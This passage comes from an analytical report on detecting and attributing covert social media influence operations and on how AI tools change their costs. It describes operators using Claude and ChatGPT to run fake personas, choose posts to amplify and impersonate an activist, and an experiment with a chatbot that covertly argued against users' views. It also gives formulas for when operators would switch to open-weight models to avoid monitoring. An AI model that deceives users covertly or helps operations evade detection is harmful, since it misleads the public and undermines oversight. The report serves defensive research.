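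To judge who ran the accounts, Fittarelli and colleagues used analysis of competing hypotheses, in which the analyst lists rival explanations and marks whether each piece of evidence fits each one. They used ten pieces of evidence to test whether the operator was Israel, the United States or any other government. Fluent Persian and skilled use of AI video fitted all three explanations, so they didn't help the researchers choose between them. The timing was more informative. Israel bombed Tehran's Evin Prison between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. on June 23, 2025, and one of the accounts posted a fake video of the strike at 12:05. The researchers concluded that an Israeli agency, or a contractor under its close supervision, was the likeliest operator, but said they couldn't be conclusive without the platform's data.

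The researchers published the whole table, so readers can dispute its reasoning. They list prior knowledge of the strikes as evidence, but they inferred it from the timing. The video appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, and they accept that a professional team could conceivably have made it that quickly. All three hypotheses attribute the operation to governments, so the table doesn't test whether an Iranian exile group ran the accounts. They rate Israeli responsibility "high" and American responsibility "medium-high." If only one government was responsible, those ratings can't both mean a probability above one half.

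### The accounts that fell silent with Iran's internet

The best natural experiment in this field involves accounts that amplified a real cause, Scottish independence. *What's Hiding Under the Kilt?* (Linvill and Warren, 2024), a paper by researchers at Clemson University, describes more than 80 X accounts that posed as British people, mostly young women. The researchers included an account only if it was recently created, had no identifiable owner, posted about independence and used images that originated within the network. It also had to belong to a group of at least four accounts whose timing and software matched too closely to be chance.

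Linvill and Warren judged that the accounts were run "by or on behalf of" Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), an elite military force. They got there through a fabricated story about American officers at Souda Bay, a naval base in Crete:

1. Microsoft had identified several websites as Iranian. Three of them shared a server address with another site, notourwar.com, which used the same version of WordPress and the same set of plug-ins.
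2. On November 16, 2023, notourwar.com published the Souda Bay story, which the researchers couldn't find anywhere earlier.
3. Three days later, the supposed Scots began promoting it with hashtags that nobody outside the network used. Thirty-five accounts took part.
4. The next day, the same text appeared on IUVM Press. In 2020, the US Justice Department had seized domains associated with IUVM, saying that they served the IRGC.

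A shared server address is weak evidence on its own. Smith and colleagues describe a Russian site whose address also hosted about 1,700 other sites. The matching software and the unique hashtags make the Clemson case much stronger. Linvill and Warren also found the phrase "Olympics with the taste of blood" on a site affiliated with IUVM just before the accounts used it. But the chain of evidence depends on Microsoft and the Justice Department having been right. It also shows only that the accounts and IUVM pushed the same material, not that an IRGC officer gave the orders.

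In June 2025, Iran's internet went down during the war with Israel, and dozens of pro-independence accounts stopped posting. Cyabra's *Uncovering Iran’s Online Manipulation Network* reports that the fake accounts it was following were silent for 16 days and then returned with different messages. Schneier (2025) remarked in *Iranian Blackout Affected Misinformation Campaigns* that this was one way to identify fake accounts. A reader, Clive Robinson, objected that a single event wasn't proof.

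Robinson had a point, especially if investigators chose the accounts because they had gone quiet. Suppose that 10,000 people regularly post about Scottish independence and that, in any given fortnight, 2% of them stop because of holidays, illness or boredom. Anyone searching for silent accounts would find 200 innocent ones.

A second outage is a much better test. If the silences were independent, only about four of the 10,000 accounts would stop both times (0.02 × 0.02 × 10,000). Iran shut down its internet again on January 8, 2026, amid nationwide protests (Almasi, 2026, *Iran’s internet blackout as media event*). UK Defence Journal reported that the same accounts stopped almost simultaneously, just after a burst of extreme claims about events in Scotland. Investigators should still compare the suspects with other Scottish accounts that post as often, because some innocent people post so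 irregularly that they would be silent during both outages.

The accounts' silence when Iran's internet was down is good evidence that their operators depended on it. It doesn't show who the operators were, because an outage would also silence a private company in Tehran or a student there with a grudge against Britain. An account that kept posting could still be part of the operation, since its operator might be abroad or have a privileged connection.

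The silences are also not evidence against the Scots who dealt with these accounts. Politicians from several parties followed one persona, "fiona," according to UK Defence Journal's *Fiona and Iran’s role in the Scottish independence debate*. The New Arab's *UK says pro-indy Scotland X accounts went silent as Iran cut net* (2026) stressed that the independence movement is a popular movement with no connection to Iran's government.

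### What X's location labels add

In November 2025, X began displaying where each account is based, the country where its owner created it, and any username changes. Human Rights Watch objected in *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) that this could expose people to repression. The change also gave investigators a little of the account information that previously only X could see.

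X's location labels contain errors, including one that placed the American author Hank Green in Japan (Fortune, 2025). Nikita Bier, X's head of product, blamed an outdated location database and said that the listed country of creation could be wrong for older accounts whose owners had joined through a VPN, according to Social Media Today. Bier promised that an update would make the tool 99.99% accurate, a figure that Fortune said nobody could independently verify. Even if the figure is right, it would mostly describe ordinary users, while an investigator needs to know the error rate among people who are hiding their location.

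A more useful label shows how an account connects to X. Huo (2025) reported for NPR that when Darren Linvill of Clemson looked up some supposedly Scottish accounts his team had long suspected, one was labeled "Connected via Iran Android App." A VPN can make a phone in Tehran appear to be in Glasgow, but it doesn't necessarily hide which country's version of the app is installed. Iran International noted that the accounts' silence in June had been circumstantial evidence until the labels supported it. The two signals are fairly independent, since a flawed location database wouldn't make an account stop posting when Iran's internet went down.

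*From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026), another Clemson paper that uses the labels, describes at least 62 accounts affiliated with the IRGC. The Jerusalem Post counted 61, with 47 on X, nine on Instagram and five on Bluesky. Some posed as Scottish, English or Irish people, and 13 posed as Latina women in Texas, California, Venezuela and Chile. Five X accounts had the label "Iran Android App." Another ten had "West Asia Android App," which is weaker evidence because the region contains many countries. If the counts don't overlap, the other 32 X accounts had neither label, and the case for including them depends on their behavior. Instagram's data placed eight of its nine accounts in Iran.

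The other accounts were linked by their behavior. The 13 Latina accounts posted at nearly the same times and in nearly the same volumes. Within 24 hours of the start of the war between Iran, Israel and the United States in February 2026, accounts that had been posting about Scottish independence or American immigration raids switched to Iranian war propaganda. *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that one supposedly British account copied a post and accidentally put a Farsi character at the start of a hashtag.

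All this evidence makes it very likely that the country is Iran, but it doesn't show whether the IRGC or another Iranian organization was responsible. The IUVM connection in the 2024 report is more relevant to that question than any number of location labels.

### Green Cicada and the limits of agreement

The Chinese network Green Cicada shows how analysts can agree on the country behind an operation without identifying who ran it. *Green Cicada Network* (2024), by the Australian security firm CyberCX, described at least 5,000 X accounts, almost certainly controlled by a language model, that reworded real people's divisive posts and boosted others by engaging with them. CyberCX found strong links to China, including an AI researcher affiliated with Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI. It also thought one person with high-end consumer hardware might have built the system.

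*A New Brood* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, February 2026) described what appeared to be its return and judged that the accounts "very likely" originated in China. According to an article from the Australian outlet Crikey, reposted by Deceptichum, 27 accounts posed as Australian, 62 as American and 41 as Filipino. The Australian ones were stolen from real people, so they had years of genuine history. Eight accounts carried information pointing directly to China. One account posing as American recommended a local farmers' market with a picture watermarked CCTV, the name of China's state broadcaster.

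Crikey also treats an earlier slip as strong evidence that somebody had instructed the network to promote China. Some of the 2024 accounts had posted that, as an AI language model, they had to follow principles set by the Chinese government. That could be a Chinese chatbot's standard refusal, which any customer might trigger, so the posts are better evidence of what software the network used than of any instructions to promote China.

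Two analysts could read both reports, each be 90% sure that the operators are in China, and still disagree about whether the Chinese state directs them. The first might notice that in November 2025 accounts of all three supposed nationalities amplified corruption accusations against the Philippine president, a frequent target of Chinese state propaganda. Seeing no financial motive for this, she might put the chance of state direction at 80% if the operators are in China. The second might remember CyberCX's lone developer, think that a contractor may be testing a product before finding a buyer, and put the same chance at 30%. Their overall estimates of Chinese state direction would be 72% and 27%, though both would agree that the network very likely came from China.

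The two investigators of Green Cicada disagree about what someone's contract or instructions contain, so collecting another thousand posts probably wouldn't resolve their disagreement. Neither claimed to have found such a contract or instructions, and Crikey reports that neither could prove the government was in charge.

### Testing the rival explanations

Commercial spam should usually be the first alternative an investigator considers, because there is so much of it. In August 2024, at least 37 X accounts posted similar messages supporting Linda Reynolds, an Australian senator involved in a defamation case. News outlets suggested a foreign operation, and her lawyer told the court that foreign states might be targeting her. Thomas (2024), in *Generative AI Will Increase Misinformation About Disinformation*, found that the accounts took both sides of politics in three countries. An account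 might claim to be a Los Angeles woman in one post and a Canadian in the next. Many followed cryptocurrency promoters, and their owners were probably building them up to sell as fake followers.

Thomas would take state involvement more seriously if accounts shared a state's propaganda in a coordinated way, or ran a long and expensive campaign with a political aim and no visible way of making money. Green Cicada's accusations against the Philippine president partly meet the first test. But spam and state activity can overlap. Researchers writing in The Strategist found evidence that the Chinese government was acquiring fake personas from criminal organizations in Southeast Asia, so a state might now be using an account that sold cryptocurrency last year.

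Content farms post about American politics because outrage attracts readers and so makes money. When X's labels revealed that many popular right-wing accounts were based abroad, Fortune reported no evidence that states ran them. Profit is a poor explanation for the Iranian network, because a business that had spent years attracting supporters of Scottish independence would be foolish to start praising Ayatollah Khamenei to them. The Clemson researchers thought Iran had used every account it had, including ones poorly suited to reaching Americans or Israelis.

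Finding that a private contractor ran an operation doesn't settle the last two claims, because a state may have hired the contractor. Graphika's *Glass Onion* describes Chinese marketing firms that placed clients' material on imitation news sites. The firms had contracts with entities linked to the Communist Party, but Graphika couldn't tell whether those clients knew about the deception. OpenAI traced the data center network to a private company with provincial government clients. A client who buys "overseas publicity" may have ordered fake American personas, or may never have asked how the firm works.

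Unpaid sympathizers are harder to rule out. A patriotic volunteer's accounts in Tehran would also go silent during an internet outage, be labelled as Iranian, and stop posting about Scotland when war broke out. The stolen photographs and the clusters of accounts with matching schedules suggest an organized team, and Clemson researchers found signs of several operators. But the team could still consist of volunteers, in which case "state-encouraged" might be the right description.

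Microsoft warns that states have run false-flag operations designed to look like another country's work. Anyone can put a Farsi character in a hashtag, but the evidence against the Scottish accounts would be much harder to fake. An impostor would have had to use an Iranian version of the app before X announced that it would make this information public, and then stop posting at the right moment in two outages.

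Stylistic evidence gives less protection against misattribution. Alethea attributed one network to the Chinese network Spamouflage with high confidence. The indicators it lists include images from a Chinese-language portal in Vancouver, a Chinese date in a file name, the phrase "Capital is bloodthirsty," hashtags at the start of posts, and agreement with Chinese diplomats. Alethea calls the indicators independent, but the first three would all be more likely if the author read Chinese. A Chinese-speaking sympathizer in Vancouver could account for most of the list, and an imitator could learn the rest from published reports about Spamouflage.

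### Why borrowed grievances hide the sponsor

Linvill and Warren could trace the accounts posing as Scots to the IRGC's media outlets because the accounts pushed a fabricated story and an odd phrase of their own. If the accounts had only reposted sincere Scottish nationalists, neither link would have existed. The researchers described the independence theme only as "not inconsistent" with Iranian sponsorship.

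A popular theme is weak evidence that a state operates an account. In the invented debate from earlier, a state operates 200 of 1,000,000 accounts, so the odds that any one account is operated are about 1 to 5,000. If 90% of operated accounts and 60% of ordinary ones complain about power bills, a complaint is 1.5 times as likely from an operated account, which improves the odds only to about 1 to 3,300. If 40% of operated accounts use a peculiar hashtag that only one ordinary account in 100,000 uses, the hashtag is 40,000 times as likely from an operated account, which raises the original odds to about 8 to 1 in favor.

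A shared target is also weak evidence that a particular state is responsible. China, Russia and Iran might all benefit from Americans' anger about electricity, and so might a rival utility. Microsoft cautions that several countries often have similar priorities, so asking who benefits is a poor way to choose among them.

The attribution in Smith and colleagues' main worked example is partly circular. Analysts collected more than 130,000 messages about corruption in Ukraine and identified 86 clusters as pro-Kremlin, based partly on whether their themes matched Kremlin propaganda. The final assessment then uses the match with Russian state messaging as evidence of Russian responsibility, although the clusters were chosen partly for that match. Ukrainians ranked corruption among their greatest concerns, so many sincere people would have posted on the same themes.

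The assessment also has better evidence, including instructions from the Digital Army of Russia and hundreds of sources with known Russian affiliations. But it concludes with high confidence only that the campaign was "state-shaped to state-coordinated." Smith and colleagues explain elsewhere that evidence of state coordination, such as contracts or technical support, may be visible only in proprietary data. They list the lack of evidence of payments and contracts as a gap. The evidence therefore supports "state-shaped" much better than "state-coordinated."

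An investigator should look closely at what the forty accounts do when they aren't boosting Whitt. The Iranian accounts revealed their origin when a war drew their attention away from Scotland. One of the stolen Australian accounts, which usually discussed life in the city of Ballarat, suddenly shared Filipino-language posts by a fugitive former congressman. If the forty accounts all turn at once to a territorial dispute in the South China Sea, the investigator will learn more about their sponsor than from a year of their posts about electricity bills. If they never do, the accurate finding may be that one operator, still unidentified, controls all forty fake American accounts.

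## How AI tools change the costs for operators and investigators

An operator with forty fake American accounts needs people to find posts like Carol Whitt's bill among millions of others and to decide every day what the accounts share. AI tools can now do part of both jobs. How much the operator saves depends on which of the operation's costs the tools reduce.

| Cost | In Whitt's case | What AI changes |
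|---|---|---|
| Finding voices to boost | Reading local posts until someone notices her bill | A model can sort far more posts than a person can read |
| Writing text | Nothing for a repost, a sentence or two for a reply | Replies become very cheap |
| Running accounts | Deciding what forty personas like, share and ignore, and when | A model can make many of these small decisions |
| Buying access | Accounts, phone numbers, internet connections, AI subscriptions | Very little |
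| Replacing losses | Rebuilding accounts that a platform removes | New profiles are cheap, but followers and a history take time |

### The price of 100,000 replies

Writing is the easiest cost to estimate. Suppose an operator wants 100,000 short replies, and each uses 1,400 input tokens and 100 output tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that AI companies count for billing. The input is larger because the model has to read the post and its instructions before writing each reply. In total, the job needs 140 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens.

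In November 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card*, a price list for business customers, priced GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50. Anthropic listed Claude Mythos 5.1, which has limited availability, at $10 and $50.

- GPT-6 Luna: (140 × $0.10) + (10 × $0.50) = $19
- GPT-6.2 Sol: (140 × $2) + (10 × $10) = $380
- Claude Mythos 5.1: (140 × $10) + (10 × $50) = $1,900
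- A person taking five minutes per reply: 500,000 minutes, or about 8,300 hours

That is roughly four years of full-time work. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) used press reports about Russian operations to estimate that their writers earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour. At those wages, the replies would cost about $11,750 to $79,400. The most expensive of the three models costs less than a sixth as much as the cheapest labor.

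Someone may still want to check the replies, which at 30 seconds each would take about 830 hours and cost between $1,175 and $7,940. That is more than it costs to write them with GPT-6.2 Sol. Under Musser's rule of thumb, using a model saves money when α > 1/p, where α is how many times faster a person can review a draft than write one, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. For example, if reviewing is four times as fast as writing, the model saves money when more than one draft in four is usable. Musser estimated savings of up to 70% for a highly reliable model. AI prices have fallen a lot since 2023, but labor was already most of the cost when people and models worked together, so cheaper tokens alone would not change that estimate much.

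Musser left the cost of social media accounts out of the calculation and warned that accounts often cost more than the content. Suppose an account costs $1 to set up, an invented figure, and the platform removes it after ten replies. The operator then needs 10,000 accounts and spends $10,000 to post 100,000 replies whose text cost $380. If each account lasts for 1,000 replies, the operator needs only 100 accounts and spends $100. Quick removal therefore adds $9,900, about 26 times the price of the text and most of what AI would save an operator who pays the lowest wages.

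Operations also may not have spent all their labor on writing before AI tools. In 2016, the Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is about 2.5 items per person per week, whereas Musser's sources expected between 5 and 25 posts an hour. Either the count leaves out most of what the staff wrote, or many of them were doing other work.

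### Choosing whom to boost

An operation that reposts Whitt saves almost no work by using AI to write, because she has already written the post. AI tools probably save more work in finding her, timing the boost and managing the accounts.

Suppose an operation decides whether to amplify 100 posts a day from each of its forty accounts, or 120,000 decisions in a month. At 15 seconds per decision, a person would need 500 hours, which would cost between $705 and $4,765 at Musser's wages. If each decision used as many tokens as a reply in the earlier example, using GPT-6 Luna for all of them would cost about $23. The operation would save hundreds or thousands of dollars even if it only amplified other people's posts.

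Nobody has published how much time or money a real operation spends choosing which voices to amplify. The closest evidence comes from surveillance. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian unit that used Claude to analyze hundreds of thousands of social media posts and pick 39 opposition accounts to monitor. It also describes a Chinese intelligence unit covering religious affairs that once had many teams of analysts. With an AI assistant, a single office was producing thousands of investigations a month. These units were looking for people to monitor rather than amplify, but they also had to search through many posts to find a few individuals.

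Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also suggest an interest in choosing targets. Detector Media, summarizing a *Foreign Affairs* article, reports that the company used AI to build profiles of hundreds of American lawmakers and public figures. AI would be much more useful to an operator for finding obscure people, such as a retired secretary with ninety followers, than for finding senators.

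The best study of an operation before and after it adopted AI is *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025). It analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 on DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 20, the site copied articles almost word for word, mostly from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site. It then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, even after the researchers excluded a slow period just before the change. The site also covered a wider range of topics.

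A plausible explanation for the increase is that the operators had more articles to choose from, because the model could translate foreign reports and add the desired slant to ordinary news. Cheaper writing is a poor explanation because copying an article had already cost almost nothing. Some articles accidentally included the model's notes, which contained importance scores for source material, such as 75 for a Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax agency. Wack and colleagues presume that the operators used these scores to select articles, but they couldn't observe the selection or rule out other changes inside the operation. They also had no information about the operation's spending.

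Text does matter when an operator writes to a speaker privately, as the supposed mother in the next county wrote to Whitt. That used to require a patient person who was fluent in English. Anthropic's 2026 report describes an operator aligned with China who was trying to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. The operator knew no Arabic but used Claude to write to people there in the regional dialect and translate their replies. In another case, people working for an exiled Iranian opposition group used about 8,400 of a real activist's posts to have Claude imitate him in live conversations with his contacts. Encouraging Whitt would be easier than either of these, and one person could use the same help to encourage dozens of people like her.

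### Running the accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the published case most like the boosting of Whitt. A commercial service ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own political persona, for clients in several countries. Claude wrote some of the comments and also decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post by somebody else.

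The service interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but that figure counts the people it approached and doesn't show how many responded. None of its content went viral. Anthropic thought the political messages resembled those of state campaigns but did not confirm that any client was a state. It also didn't report what the service charged or whether Claude made better choices than a junior employee would have.

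Chinese companies have been trying to automate the same decisions. In *Outsourcing Influence*, a study for the German Marshall Fund, Ohlberg (2026) reports that GoLaxy was experimenting with systems that produce comments, reposts and likes without human direction. Most Chinese products were still semiautomatic, with software assigning tasks to human commenters. Ohlberg expects AI to be especially useful for foreign campaigns because few staff know foreign languages well enough.

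GoLaxy also shows how platforms can raise operators' costs again. Western platforms were detecting bulk automation, so the company tried to make each persona behave consistently like one person in one place. That made the accounts harder to detect but also harder to run in large numbers. The documents suggest that GoLaxy struggled to create personas on Facebook and was short of money.

In November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy wrote that they had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign like the one GoLaxy described. Anthropic has since reported that a Turkish technology company used Claude to build a system for Malaysian politics, with about 1,000 fake X accounts and a dashboard for controlling them. The system could also inflate a real politician's numbers, and one request was for a million artificial views for an account belonging to Malaysia's prime minister. The dashboard recorded millions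 of views for one senior official, but Anthropic couldn't verify the company's figures and found no evidence that the operation had spread into real communities.

Controlled tests give some idea of how much a model could do alone. In *The robots are trying to destroy democracy, but first, a typo*, endhitz reports that researchers at the University of Southern California have demonstrated autonomous propaganda agents. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarizes a test in which Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model two simulated campaigns, each with 70 criteria for success. The model did better than its predecessors, but it needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not manage personas and networks effectively on its own. The version with full safety training refused almost everything.

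The simulation result is consistent with the 2025 case, in which people had built the software and set the political goals, and Claude made small decisions within that system. In the simulation, a model had to do much more of the work. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the result is a poor guide to how much an operator could automate now. A simulation may also be easier than a real campaign if no platform is removing the accounts.

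### Cheap output and scarce attention

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed well-documented operations that used AI and found that they had become faster and larger without becoming more convincing. The operations reached few real people, and their material included clumsy grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and watermarked profile pictures. One Chinese network disguised articles from the state broadcaster CGTN as independent news but published some with CGTN's logo on the picture.

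Careless operations are also easier to find, so a review of known cases will tend to make operators look less competent than they are. An operation that only reposts real people produces no synthetic presenters or broken sentences for investigators to notice. The review is therefore good evidence about content factories but weak evidence about accounts that boost someone like Whitt. It is also more than a year old, and the models have improved since.

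Anthropic's 2026 report is a useful comparison because the company finds many operations through their prompts, before anyone can judge the finished posts. Most of the content it found in nine cases drew little or no real engagement. One French advertising agency had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but they drew little engagement. The widest real audiences belonged to state media outlets that already had a following, including a radio station in the Central African Republic.

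AI-written propaganda can persuade readers. Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about Ukraine from DC Weekly, some from the period when the site copied its articles and some from the period when it used AI to write them. Both kinds increased agreement with the article's main claim. The AI-written articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because participants were shown the articles in a survey, the study did not test whether DC Weekly could attract readers.

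In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom chatbot. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that covertly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The rest kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

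| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support on a yes-or-no measure | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change was too small to distinguish from zero. About 40% of the covert group never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had chosen one that suits many everyday conversations and, after five weeks, added features that encouraged people to talk about economics. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the result, because participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but changed their views no more. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

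The experiment tested a company manipulating its own chatbot. An operator boosting Whitt can introduce its message more easily, because people reading about electricity bills have already chosen the subject. The operator also may not need to change anyone's mind if it wants to make an existing complaint look more common. But in both cases, AI helps much more with producing messages than with getting people to pay attention to them.

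### What AI companies can see

An AI company may see an operation being planned, while a social media company usually sees it after it has begun posting. Anthropic's 2026 report describes Iranian operators who used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, which Anthropic blocks in Iran, and then repeatedly named their own institutions, locations and jobs in their conversations.

Anthropic's staff found the 2025 commercial service using tools that summarize large numbers of conversations and classifiers that flag harmful requests. Companies also warn one another. A tip from OpenAI about someone returning to its platform led Anthropic to an operator in Kenya who was ordering political tweets in batches of exactly 50. The case shows that an operator banned by one AI company can move to another. Another operator, in Bangladesh, rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

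Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe an operation once it goes live and depends on outside research and data from other platforms. Even when a company can read the prompts, it may not learn who is behind them. One user in OpenAI's tariffs case described a set of social media accounts as a "water army," a Chinese term for accounts that flood online discussions, but OpenAI couldn't establish which institution the operators belonged to.

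OpenAI also found X accounts that amplified this group's posts but didn't appear to have published any text from ChatGPT. Its investigators linked them to the group through their interactions on X. If the forty accounts only repost Whitt, an AI company has no text to match, though it could still see the operator asking a model which posts to share. But a request to find people angry about their power bills could also come from a reporter, a consumer group or the utility's own customer service department. Unless the user also mentions fake accounts or a hidden client, banning the user would usually be a mistake.

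### What investigators gain from the same models

Outside investigators can use cheap models to sort posts too. Suppose a university lab has collected a million posts about electricity prices and wants to find those that might be part of an operation. If each post needs 300 input tokens and 10 output tokens, GPT-6 Luna could label them all for about $35. A person taking 15 seconds per post would need almost 4,200 hours.

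The lab then has to check the results. With the 1% false positive rate from the earlier example, ruling out about 10,000 false alarms at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours. Some checks also need evidence that a model can't get from the posts, such as the account owner's answers in a phone call.

Operators can probably save more than investigators by using AI models to sort posts and accounts, because they can use the models' labels without checking them. If a model picks a dull post to amplify, the operation only wastes some reposts. Investigators need to check the labels because an error could put an innocent person on a published list of foreign accounts.

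AI also changes the clues available to investigators. Musser points out that they rely heavily on copied text, which operators no longer need if they use a language model. But careless operators publish model output by mistake. DC Weekly published a model's scores, and some Green Cicada accounts posted remarks about being AI. Neither change makes much difference to detecting plain reposts.

Other sources of information are shrinking. FBI tips helped Facebook find Peace Data and the Instagram network run from Mexico and Venezuela. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the FBI, CISA and the State Department have each cut the offices that exchanged such information with companies. In it, C. Shawn Eib, who leads investigations at Alethea, says that AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence services. Investigators may therefore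 have to identify more operators with fewer tips.

### When operators run their own models

A company can see this activity only when operators use its servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Its developer might record who downloads it, but can't see what they do with it.

Musser worked out when this would matter to an operator choosing between a monitored model and an open one. If both cost the same to run, the monitored model remains cheaper only while

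Pλ < c × (p₁ − p₂) ÷ p₂

Here P is the cost of recovering from a ban, λ is the chance that a draft leads to a ban, and c is the cost of producing and reviewing a draft. The shares of usable drafts are p₁ for the monitored model and p₂ for the open one. The left side is the expected cost of a ban, and the right side is what the operator saves by using the better model.

Musser assumed that recovering from a ban would take a worker between half an hour and two hours, at an average cost of about $7. Good monitoring could add as much as $3.5 million to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign if the operator's only alternative were writing by hand. If an open model 90% as good were available, and both models produced usable drafts more than half the time, monitoring would add less than $250,000. A 0.2% chance of a ban per draft would be enough to make the operator switch to the open model.

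The formula suggests that operators who boost real people have the least reason to stay with a monitored service. Recognizing an angry post about a power bill is easier than writing a convincing reply to it, so a weaker model may do it just as well. If p₁ and p₂ are equal, the right side of the formula is zero, and any risk of a ban favors the open model. Setting up the computers and software for an open model also costs money, which may be one reason some operators don't do it. The Iranian operators went to some trouble to use Claude. GoLaxy, however, says it has built models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, into its monitoring systems.

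When an operator switches to running its own model, investigators lose the prompts, the drafts and any work reports that the operator asked a model to edit. No AI company can ban the operator or warn the platforms. The number of cases that OpenAI and Anthropic report also becomes harder to interpret, because a fall could mean fewer operations or more operators running their own models. X or Facebook would still have the forty accounts' login records, device data and repost times, whichever model the operator had used to pick out Whitt's bill.

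## Measuring whether the amplification reached anyone

An investigator can sometimes show that forty fake accounts boosted Carol Whitt's post about her electricity bill, and identify the country behind them, without knowing whether any real person saw the post because of them. As DiResta puts it, "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." Impact can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

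| What to measure | In Whitt's case | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | The forty accounts repost her bill | The accounts' public posts |
| Exposure | Her post appears on real people's screens | The platform's viewing records |
| Engagement | Real people like it, share it or reply | Public counts, minus the operation's own accounts |
| Change of opinion | Readers get angrier at the utility than they otherwise would have | Surveys before and after, or an experiment |
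| Change of policy | Regulators refuse a rate increase | Hearing records, officials' emails, interviews |

The numbers usually shrink from one row to the next. But a post that only thirty people read can still affect policy if one of them sits on the utilities commission.

### The audience Whitt would have had anyway

When operators invent a speaker, they create the speaker's whole audience. But Whitt already had ninety followers, and some of them would have seen and shared her bill anyway. The extra reach is the difference between the audience her post got and the audience it would have got if the forty accounts had done nothing. Nobody can observe that second audience, so the investigator has to estimate its size.

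A rough estimate may be enough for somebody as obscure as Whitt. If her posts usually get 60 views and this one got 12,000, nearly all the viewers were new. The investigator then has to find out whether those viewers came from the forty accounts or from another source, such as a local newspaper that linked to her.

The commentator with 300,000 followers is a harder case. Suppose his videos about energy usually get 400,000 views, and one that operated accounts boosted got 460,000. A cold January could explain the extra 60,000 views. A similar commentator whom nobody boosted went from 300,000 views to 345,000 that month, a rise of 15%, and the same rise would have taken the first commentator to 460,000 without any boost. Even this comparison could mislead, because operators may choose videos that are already gaining views quickly.

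Random assignment removes that problem. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) randomly gave each of 93,019 Reddit posts one upvote, one downvote or no vote between September 2013 and January 2014, and checked each post's score four days later. A single upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, not counting the added vote, and made the post about 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. Upvoted comments showed no such gain. Reddit ranks posts partly by votes, so the extra vote may have put a post in front of more people, or later voters may have imitated the first.

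Outsiders can sometimes find a natural experiment instead. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) studied hashtags that organizers had pushed onto Twitter's list of trending topics. In Turkey, attackers made hijacked accounts post a hashtag and delete the posts within seconds. In India, volunteers for the BJP, a leading party, pasted prewritten messages at an agreed time. No outside event explained these hashtags' popularity, so the researchers could exclude the manufactured tweets and count the new ones that appeared once a hashtag was trending. The number rose by 60% to 130%, but that was only about one extra tweet a minute, and the effect soon faded. The list did bring in people with few connections to those already using the hashtag.

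Many reposts may not mean a much larger audience. Toya and colleagues matched posts on X that accounts had reposted repeatedly with similar posts that had no repeats. A post's later audience grew with the usual reach of the account reposting it, not with the number of repeats. Reactions grew faster than the number of people reacting, because each repeat counted as a reaction. Toya and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of repeating a post from the effect of which posts accounts chose to repeat. Still, forty accounts with hardly any followers may add little to Whitt's audience however often they repost her.

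Another approach is to train a model to predict how much engagement a post would have received under different conditions. Tian and Rizoiu (2025), in *Estimating Online Influence Needs Causal Modeling! Counterfactual Analysis of Social Media Engagement*, did this with Google search interest as the changing condition, and predicted engagement 15% to 22% better than existing methods. But they assumed that other influences, including coordinated networks, had a minimal effect. An investigator of covert amplification can't assume that, because the network's effect is what they are trying to measure.

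A platform could measure extra reach more directly. Once X had identified the forty accounts, it could hide their reposts from a random half of its users for a few days before removing the accounts, then compare how many people in each half saw Whitt's bill. People in one half would still share the bill with people in the other, so the difference would probably understate the effect. X would also have to leave the operation partly running during the test.

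### The Breakout Scale

Investigators usually have to publish without any such comparison. In 2020, Nimmo proposed a quicker method in *The Breakout Scale*, which sorts operations into six categories by how far their material has spread. Brookings, which published the scale, notes that analysts can use it without measuring changes in anyone's behavior.

| Category | Where the material has spread | How Whitt's bill might get there |
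|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Ohio critics of the utility share it on X |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The same critics post it on Facebook too, or farmers and retirees also share it on X |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Farmers share it on X and retirees on Facebook |
| 4 | Mainstream media | A Cleveland television station reports on it |
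| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people | A candidate for governor reads it out at a rally |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The utilities commission opens an inquiry |

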